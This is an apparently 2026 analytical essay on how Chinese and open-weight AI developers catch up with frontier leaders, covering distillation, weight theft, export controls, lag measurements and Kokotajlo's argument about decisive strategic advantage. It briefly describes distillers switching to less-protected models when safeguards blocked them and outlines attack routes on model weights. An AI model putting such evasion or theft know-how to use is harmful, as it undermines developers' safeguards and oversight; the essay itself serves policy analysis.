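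Even the remaining exchanges could be useful. The same cut would leave between 1.5 and 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, more than the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment. If the full reasoning is hidden, followers can still train on summaries. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude's complete reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent.

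Defences also cost money. Anthropic says it has turned away meaningful revenue, and its measures inconvenience some legitimate customers. Distillers can also switch to a less protected model. According to Anthropic, when safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempts to copy Fable's hacking skills, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. A leader can therefore protect capabilities unique to its own model more easily than those that several competitors also sell.

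### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release gives followers a finished model that they can run, modify and train further. They can download it for free, and the developer can't take it back.

The leader can keep its weights private, but it can't stop another developer from releasing a model that is nearly as good. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But Moonshot said K3's overall performance trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, CyberScoop reports.

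Such releases also make distillation harder to contain. Once one company has put distilled abilities into an open-weight model, others can copy them from that model without contacting the original seller.

### Departing staff and independent discovery

When staff move to a competitor, they take knowledge that papers usually omit, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong. The new employer can use this knowledge within weeks, for the price of a salary. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and nostalgebraist, comparing the two companies, judges that Anthropic has since taken the lead.

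Employers can limit what each employee knows and sue over stolen trade secrets, but they can't make people forget general lessons. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Borders and immigration rules probably make it harder for employees to move between countries than between neighbouring companies.

Followers can discover a leader's methods independently, because researchers who read the same papers and face the same problems often try similar ideas. In the same week in January 2025 that DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot announced a reasoning model that it had also trained with reinforcement learning. Both companies had the example of o1 to start from, but neither needed the other's method. The leader can't prevent independent discovery by guarding its secrets. At most, its government can deny followers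 the chips they need to test their ideas.

### Theft of weights and methods

Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) would give a follower all of the model's abilities at once, while distillation passes on only some of them. A secret model can also be stolen, because theft doesn't require the leader to sell anything.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

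1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states.
5. The top-priority operations of those same states.

The fourth and fifth levels matter most for a race between great powers. To reach them, a developer has to keep weights on fewer machines, give fewer people access and control every route by which data can leave. It can also limit transfer speeds, because the files are so large that copying a terabyte at one megabit per second would take about 93 days. These restrictions make research slower and less convenient, so a racing developer has a reason to put them off.

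Methods are harder to protect than weights because a valuable idea may fit on one page. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A stolen method takes longer to use than stolen weights, since the follower still has to train a model, but it also helps train later models.

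### Why copying may stop short of the frontier

A follower can't begin distilling a stronger model until it can access that model. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and puts it on sale in May. A follower that needs three months to collect data and train will finish in August, seven months after the leader. If the leader never sells the model, the follower can't distil it. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not made available to the general public.

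A follower can use distillation to reach a good starting point and then improve the model through its own reinforcement learning, possibly beyond its teacher in some skills. Yet DeepSeek's researchers concluded from their experiments that going beyond the current frontier may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which need compute. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as defences improve.

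A complete copy has limits too. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Serving millions of people or running thousands of automated researchers takes far more chips. A follower that stole a model capable of AI research could start its own loop of self-improvement, but with a fifth of the leader's chips it could run only about a fifth as many copies. It would also have to learn how to train the next model, since the weights do not include the training code or data.

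### Chip export controls as a brake

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls limit access to computing power, the one input that almost every kind of copying requires.

China has much less compute than the United States. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 per cent and China's at 14. Export controls explain only part of the gap, because American companies have also spent heavily on data centres. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money.

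Chinese developers can also get around some of the export controls. CNAS lists smuggling, renting computers abroad and domestic production as ways they make up the shortfall, and US officials have accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. American export rules do not treat cloud computing or paid access to a model as controlled goods. Distillation weakens the controls further, because the stronger model's share of the computation runs on American chips.

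Burke argues that scarcity pushed Chinese laboratories towards more efficient methods. These methods may have reduced the effect of the controls, but they don't remove the American advantage in compute. Once Chinese companies publish an efficient method, American companies can run it on five times as many chips.

Chinese developers have remained months behind the American frontier, which is evidence that the chip controls have not stopped them from catching up with earlier models. Nobody can observe how far behind they would have been without the controls. The case that chip limits slow followers is strongest for running AI at scale and for original research, which takes many experiments, and weaker for reproducing a single model once someone else has shown how.

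## How far followers have been behind, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to late 2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models were usually three months to a year behind the best American ones. Several American laboratories held the lead at different times, but none kept it. Estimates of the gap vary widely. In spring 2026, one Chinese model was estimated to be either two or eight months behind, depending on who had chosen the tests.

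### Turning a score into months

The longest record uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply scores on it rise with ability, then gives each AI model the capability score that best fits all its results. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

The research group Epoch AI, which runs the index, measures China's lag for each day. It takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day when the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since then. It averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

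The same rule works for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. K3 scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September. The best American score was 156.2 until 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.6, so K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out. The day before, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was 7.1 months. No Chinese model had beaten K3 by 1 September, so the lag had risen to 5.9 months.

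A lag measured this way grows by a day every day, then drops suddenly when the follower releases a better model. It is also sensitive to small errors in scores. The 90 per cent confidence interval for K3's score is about five points wide, and if K3 had scored just a quarter of a point more, it would have counted as equal to GPT-5.4 Pro and its lag on release would have been 2.8 months.

Epoch AI uses a more lenient test for open-weight models, counting one as caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. By that test, open models were an average of three months behind between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind between January and May 2026. If the open model has to score higher, the 2026 figure rises to six months. The average score gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than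 eight months apart, so the four-month figure probably understates how far behind open models were.

The lenient test also helps explain why open models seem closer to the frontier than Chinese models do, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Another reason is that some open models were American, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Released in July 2024, it scored about as high as GPT-4o had two months earlier and well above any Chinese model of the time.

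### The US government's tests

In spring 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning (CAISI, 2026). Two of the benchmarks were not public.

CAISI estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of success is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it succeeds half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. On this measure, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

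The next result was somewhat better for China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June 2026 model matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, putting it about six months behind. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older.

### Gaps in per cent

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports a much smaller gap between American and Chinese models. It put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The two countries' models had traded first place several times since early 2025.

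That percentage comes from a leaderboard on which people compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If the top rating is 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and under the usual formula the leader would win about 56 per cent of the votes. The percentage means little by itself, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing any model's chance of winning.

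Bloomberg Intelligence also reports the gap as a percentage, which fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reports that the gap narrowed to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Converting these percentages to a lag in months would also require knowing how fast the leader's score on the same scale has been rising.

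### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made the disagreement public. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had been reassured by estimates that the US led by six to 12 months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up.

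The best evidence for that view came from votes on website design. The Decoder reports that K3 scored 1,679 and the runner-up, Claude Fable 5, scored 1,631. A 48-point lead corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of votes between the two.

But K3 was well behind the best American models on harder tasks. It solved about 39 per cent of the most difficult problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. In the British and American testing centres' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 attacked a simulated company network and completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best models ran their own code on the target for about 20 of the flaws, while K3 did so for none.

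In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the overall lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess.

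K3 had therefore caught up in some commercially useful work, but the results in mathematics and hacking contradict the claim that China had caught up in general.

### Why the estimates differ

Some tests are now so easy that they no longer separate the best models. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored within a point and a half of each other on all three of CAISI's mathematics contests, because both got nearly everything right. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An average that includes many easy tests will show a small gap.

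Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, and they choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, using a list of tests it had fixed in advance, estimated a gap of eight months. The difference doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained for the benchmarks it reported, since CAISI's tests may measure other skills. But Epoch AI finds that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and warns that its own figures may therefore understate the gap.

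Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot tested K3 at its maximum effort setting, which typically used many more tokens than similar tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that needs more computing to reach the same score is less useful to a developer with few chips.

Then there are the models that laboratories keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161, which no public model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. If the February version was already that good, the gap between the best American and Chinese models at the start of March was about 13 points, while the public record shows 8. (Chinese developers may have had unreleased models too.)

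Counting Mythos Preview would raise K3's lag only slightly, from 4.4 to 4.7 months. Lag is usually measured by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A racing developer cares more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which nobody can measure until it happens. By extending each company's trend, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, nearly nine months after Anthropic announced it, with a plausible range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months.

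### The same lag at a faster pace

Before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the ECI rose by about 6 points a year. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A seven-month lag would have meant a gap of 3.5 points at the old pace and would mean about 8 points at the new one. To keep the gap at 3.5 points, a follower would have had to cut its lag to three months.

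Mowshowitz makes the same point about K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

### Changes of leader in the United States

Since 2023, every model with the highest ECI score has been American, but three companies have held the lead at different times. The table lists each change of leader in Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026.

| Company that took the lead | Model | Date | Score | Days the company stayed in front |
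|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 216 |
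| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | at least 84 |

After GPT-4, no company held the lead for much more than seven months. The largest jump, 6.6 points, came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, but that lead lasted only 200 days. Some changes of leader are uncertain because the scores are so close. Fable 5, for example, beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, and their margins of error overlap almost completely.

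By 1 September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only American companies ahead of China. K3 scored slightly higher than the best models that Google, xAI and Meta had in the data by then, although the differences are within the margins of error.

### Whether the gap is closing

Followers have matched every level the leader had reached by early 2026, but the gap has not closed steadily. The best Chinese model was 3 ECI points behind the best American one after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, nearly 11 behind after GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, and 5 behind after K3 came out.

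Estimates of the lag in months also differ on whether it is shrinking or growing. The British testing centre put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open models rose from three months to four. Trend lines fitted by scaling01 show Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

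The newest assessment is less favourable to China than Bloomberg's shrinking percentages. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November), Ahmed (2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chips and the American crackdown on distillation.

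## Whether past catch-up predicts catch-up after transformative AI

By late 2026, followers had matched every level of capability that leaders had reached by the start of the year. They caught up while people still did much of the research and leading companies usually sold their best models soon after finishing them, and both conditions may change. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up, so at least one leader wants to end this pattern of catch-up.

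How quickly a follower could catch a leader that halts would depend on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a follower that each month gains *a* from its own research and copies a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap, *G*. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks, leaving less to copy each month. The follower draws level after ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δ*G*/*a* is the initial ratio of copying to its own research. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if *u* were about 3.9, which means that copying would supply about 80 per cent of its progress at the start.

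If all copying stopped, that follower would move at a fifth of its former speed and take about 30 months to cover the distance it used to cover in six. The result is sensitive to the inputs. With a lead of eight months, copying supplies only 58 per cent of the follower's speed, and the follower would need about 19 months. The 12-month figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, and nobody has directly measured the share that copying supplies.

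### What could weaken copying

A leader can stop rivals from distilling its best model by keeping the model to itself. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, Anthropic had still not released Mythos Preview to the public four months after its staff began using it. The essay favours prompt release for safety reasons, but concedes that release shrinks the leader's lead because rivals can distil the model or use it in their own research. As models get better at AI research, selling them helps rivals more. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, gives better-than-even odds that developers will not put superhuman AI researchers on general sale before they reach superintelligence.

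A leader can keep selling its models while trying to limit how much they help competitors. Anthropic has begun trying to stop customers from using its models for frontier AI research. In the economic model of *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a leader can distil its own model, and the threat of doing so can make a competitor less willing to distil it. If leaders close themselves off, small differences between laboratories may add up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) simulates laboratories that improve their own AI but exchange little with one another, and the differences between them grow gradually over successive rounds of improvement.

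Followers now learn a lot from staff who change jobs, but once AI does the research, a leader may need very few people who understand its methods. Kokotajlo adds that leaks would still spread at human speed. If a follower takes six months to hear of a method and put it to use, and AI has made the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader will meanwhile have made five years of progress at today's pace. But a spy who stole the model that does the research would no longer need informants.

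It is unclear whether theft will get harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that developers may use AI to block intrusions reliably, but that this depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which nobody yet knows. A leader could at least use a better model than its attackers have to search its own systems for flaws. But Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI laboratories assume China has probably penetrated those laboratories already.

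Compute will matter more when chips run the researchers as well as the experiments. For now, a company short of chips can partly compensate with talented staff. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 per cent. If each company devoted the same fraction of its compute to automated research, OpenAI would have five to ten times as many automated researchers as DeepSeek. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. A country can partly correct such an imbalance by pooling its chips, because the compute in a single project is what matters. The AI Futures Project thinks China could take the lead if it pooled its chips better than the United States did.

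Finally, the gap in capabilities might widen even if followers stay the same number of months behind the leader as in the past. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model. In the forecast for February 2029, the leader's best internal AI makes software research 84 times as fast, while AI from three months earlier makes it 9 times as fast. By May the figures are 1,700 and 84. A follower three months behind therefore has AI that speeds up research less than the leader's by a factor of about 9 in February and 20 in May. These numbers could be wildly wrong, but on any superexponential path, the same lag in months produces a growing gap.

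### What could keep followers close

The economist Parker Whitfill doubts that recursive self-improvement protects a lead in the way its supporters suppose. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a follower that obtained GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps, and might even move ahead.

This depends on how the follower gets the model. If it buys access, it rents research labour that runs on the leader's chips, which also eases its own shortage of compute. But the leader can limit each customer's use, refuse requests that involve AI research, or sell only a weaker model. If the follower steals the model, it avoids these limits but has to run the model on its own chips. Whitfill's argument is therefore strong while leaders sell their best models or guard them badly, but much weaker if they withhold those models and guard them well.

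Followers will automate their research as well. Copying is a form of research that starts with extra clues, such as a working product, so AI that speeds up discovery should speed up copying at least as much. That answers Kokotajlo's point about human speed if both sides have similar AI. But in the forecast for February 2029, a follower three months behind would have AI that multiplies its copying speed by 9, while the leader's AI would multiply its discovery speed by 84.

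A developer that withholds a model also loses revenue that could have bought compute. Developers earn back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors match it. The US government began delaying releases in June 2026. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called this "hugely bearish" for investors, and predicted lower valuations for laboratories whose best products were delayed. A developer gains from selling if the revenue funds more research than the sale gives away to rivals.

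A reader of *Model access for third-parties* raised this objection, asking how laboratories could sustain exponential revenue growth without releasing better models. The post's author replied that they might rely on income from existing models, show new ones privately to investors, or seek government money, but gave only about a 10 per cent chance that Mythos-level models would be the last on general sale. Anthropic has since begun selling Claude Fable 5, which scores slightly higher than scaling01's estimate for the early Mythos Preview. The need for revenue seems a good reason to expect laboratories to sell their models some time after using them internally, but a weaker reason to expect them to sell immediately. A laboratory backed by a rich government could hold its models back for longer.

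Competition limits how much any one company gains by holding back. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Within a month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in three of ten. That difference is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at such attacks, because each model made only ten attempts.

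Since Anthropic had given Mythos to only about 40 organisations, GPT-5.5 is some of the best evidence that a follower can catch up without buying the leader's model. But OpenAI was a peer with plenty of chips, and it was probably training GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that the two leaders were close than that a Chinese company with a tenth of the compute could catch up. OpenAI also restricted the skill, offering models with fewer guardrails only to vetted defenders.

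*Are open models catching up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In its account, one laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each era, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. This cycle would probably continue if new eras kept arriving at the old pace. But if AI systems doing research started a new era every few months, followers might still be working out the leader's last advance when the next era began.

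### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single winner could emerge even if progress is gradual, because a lead of four months to three years could matter as much as a 30-year lead did in the Industrial Revolution. He compared nations across time using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90 per cent of the time. He estimated that the strongest nation was on several occasions at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo thought leads of the length his argument requires were common in technology and that a company might keep one.

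A commenter objected that Germany's army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel and munitions because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied it. Kokotajlo answered that the army would have conquered western Europe before that happened. The disagreement is hard to settle, but an advantage in equipment depends on an economy able to support it.

A more general objection is that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a model in which projects either publish their ideas or hoard them. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 ideas a year, the leading project discovers ten and keeps them secret, and the second project discovers eight and keeps them secret. The leader can then use 100 new ideas a year and the second project 98. After five years the leader is ten ideas ahead of its nearest rival, although it has made less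 than a tenth of the discoveries. In this model, a project can extend its lead without out-innovating the rest of the world, because it uses the world's published ideas as well as its own secret ones.

Rivals could respond by forming a coalition and withholding their ideas from the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult, because a large coalition leaks more than a single company does, and because several coalitions of similar strength seemed more likely to him than one united against the leader.

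Paul Christiano argued in the comments that a company that refuses to sell its technology falls behind in compute, because companies that sell theirs earn money to develop more. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company, and that a government could fund a secretive project by taxing the whole economy. They disagreed less about countries. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, with this taking less and less time as progress accelerated.

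Another commenter noted that the 30-year figure came from countries that were already a sizeable part of the world. A project that spends a hundred-thousandth of the world's income would have to double about 17 times to match the world, so it presumably needs a much longer lead. Kokotajlo offered the counterexample of Hernán Cortés, who ruled Mexico within three years of landing with a tiny force. Cortés's conquest shows that small groups can sometimes take over large societies, but it only weakly supports a calculation based on national power.

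In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo withdrew his central argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example above, the second project gains 98 ideas a year, so a ten-idea lead equals about 37 days. If everyone suddenly innovates ten times as fast, the same lead lasts less than four days, and the leader would need to hoard 100 ideas to stay 37 days ahead.

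The correction removes most of the support that acceleration gave the essay's argument. Faster progress shortens the time needed for dominance, but it also shortens the leader's lead in months, and the leader is still only ten ideas ahead. Kokotajlo compares two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind pushing both cars, the time gap shrinks sharply.

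A decisive advantage therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo suggests in his review that such an advantage would probably be possible if a single company did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he offers no calculation for that threshold. He thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than in earlier periods, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as the technology. Withholding models and automating research would both increase the share of the leader's progress that comes from secret work, so the flaw he found in the 2019 argument may matter less if the leading companies keep their work secret.

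### Evidence that would separate the two views

One useful measurement is the delay between a developer's first internal use of a model and its release of an equally good one. For Mythos Preview, the delay was about three and a half months if measured to Claude Fable 5's release on 9 June, though American export controls then held up wider access. *Model access for third-parties* predicts delays of three to six months. If delays grew to a year, a follower that relied on distillation would be learning from year-old models. Outsiders can track the delay only if developers disclose when internal use began and how well the model performed.

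It would also help to compare how quickly followers acquire skills that leaders sell and skills that they withhold, and hacking is the best case so far. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British testing centre AISI, found a lag of four to seven months. It matched open-weight models with closed ones from before the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

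Kimi K3 did much worse at attacking software than at building websites, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. Followers may find it harder to copy skills that sellers restrict. If Chinese developers match Mythos Preview's hacking ability around the end of 2026, when scaling01 expects them to match it overall, withholding the model will have made little difference. If they are still well short in mid-2027, the case for a lasting lead will be stronger. Even then the evidence won't be conclusive, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since sold models of similar general ability, with safeguards on their use for hacking.

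Kokotajlo's correction suggests a third thing to watch, which is whether lags shrink when progress speeds up, as they should if most progress comes from ideas that everyone can use. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier is advancing faster, but the average lag of open-weight models has grown slightly, to four months. This is modest evidence that leaders' progress comes from their own work. The lag could also reflect the time any follower needs to train and release a model, however much it copies.

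## Whether a technical lead becomes commercial dominance

A company that is months ahead in AI still has to persuade customers to pay for the difference and to keep paying once competitors sell something similar. Economic research on first-mover advantage suggests that being first helps much less than people tend to assume, and so far the AI market fits that pattern.

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviews the research and identifies three main sources of advantage. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology by learning from experience or winning a race for patents. It can acquire scarce assets before its rivals do. It can also win customers who would later find it costly to switch.

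Latecomers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's investments and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A technological shift may give them a new way into the market, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt to change. Lieberman has since become arguably the field's most vocal sceptic, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip on entrepreneurs*.

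### How often pioneers stay in front

In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis traced the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to personal computers. They relied on records from the time because earlier studies had left out failed companies and let survivors describe themselves as pioneers.

Golder and Tellis could identify the first company to sell the product in 36 of the categories. Of these pioneers, 47 per cent had failed (sales under the original brand name had ended). The pioneers' mean market share was 10 per cent, counting failures as zero, and only four of the 36 still led their markets. In categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer's lead lasted a median of five years. Pioneers failed more often in durable goods (67 per cent) than in other goods (28 per cent), and Golder and Tellis attributed the difference to faster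 technological change in durable goods.

Companies that led a market when it started to grow did much better than pioneers. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, yet only 8 per cent of them failed and 53 per cent still led. Golder and Tellis credit these companies' willingness to commit large resources. For example, MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, but IBM, which entered in 1981, led the market at the time of the study.

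The sample probably overstates pioneers' success, since Golder and Tellis deliberately included some famous ones. But they measured market share, not profit, so some of the failed pioneers may have made good money first. Few of the products they studied could speed up the development of their own successors, as AI can.

Established leaders last longer. ARF's *Key elements of long term market leadership* summarises a later study of 125 categories, in which half of the leading brands lost their position within periods of 12 to 52 years and almost never regained it. In AI, by contrast, OpenAI has several times lost the technical lead and regained it within weeks or months, so the market is far from settled.

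### OpenAI's early lead and what became of it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It reported 100 million weekly users a year later and 800 million in October 2025. Google started behind, but its Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million that October, according to its parent company, Alphabet. ChatGPT's lead was larger than the difference between these figures, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week.

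Having the most users did not keep OpenAI ahead in revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) shows Anthropic overtaking OpenAI during 2026 in annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. The October figures in the table come from *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) and *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

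| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion | $9 billion |
| July to August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| October 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion |

The two columns count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion, so Anthropic's lead in October was about 16 per cent rather than 62.

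Even that lead looks fragile. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a rough patch in the practical quality of Anthropic's models, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. By August, OpenAI was regaining ground among American businesses, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. Revenue seems to follow model quality within months, so a technical lead is valuable, but a company can lose the revenue about as fast as it loses the lead.

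The best monthly data on business customers come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. Its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In October, 44.8 per cent of them paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Ramp's economist (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The shares reported in August were 43.5, 39.7 and 4.0 per cent (方, 2026, *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*), so all three companies had gained customers, and SpaceXAI had grown fastest.

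These are shares of businesses, not of spending, so a company that pays $20 a month counts as much as one that pays $2 million. They probably also understate Google's share, because Google bundles AI with its office software.

### Switching costs and learning from users

Ramp's figures suggest that switching costs are low. In October, 56.8 per cent of the businesses in its sample paid for some AI product, 44.8 per cent paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. At least 28.6 per cent therefore paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8). This means that at least 63.8 per cent of Anthropic's customers in the sample also paid OpenAI, and could move work between the two without finding a new supplier.

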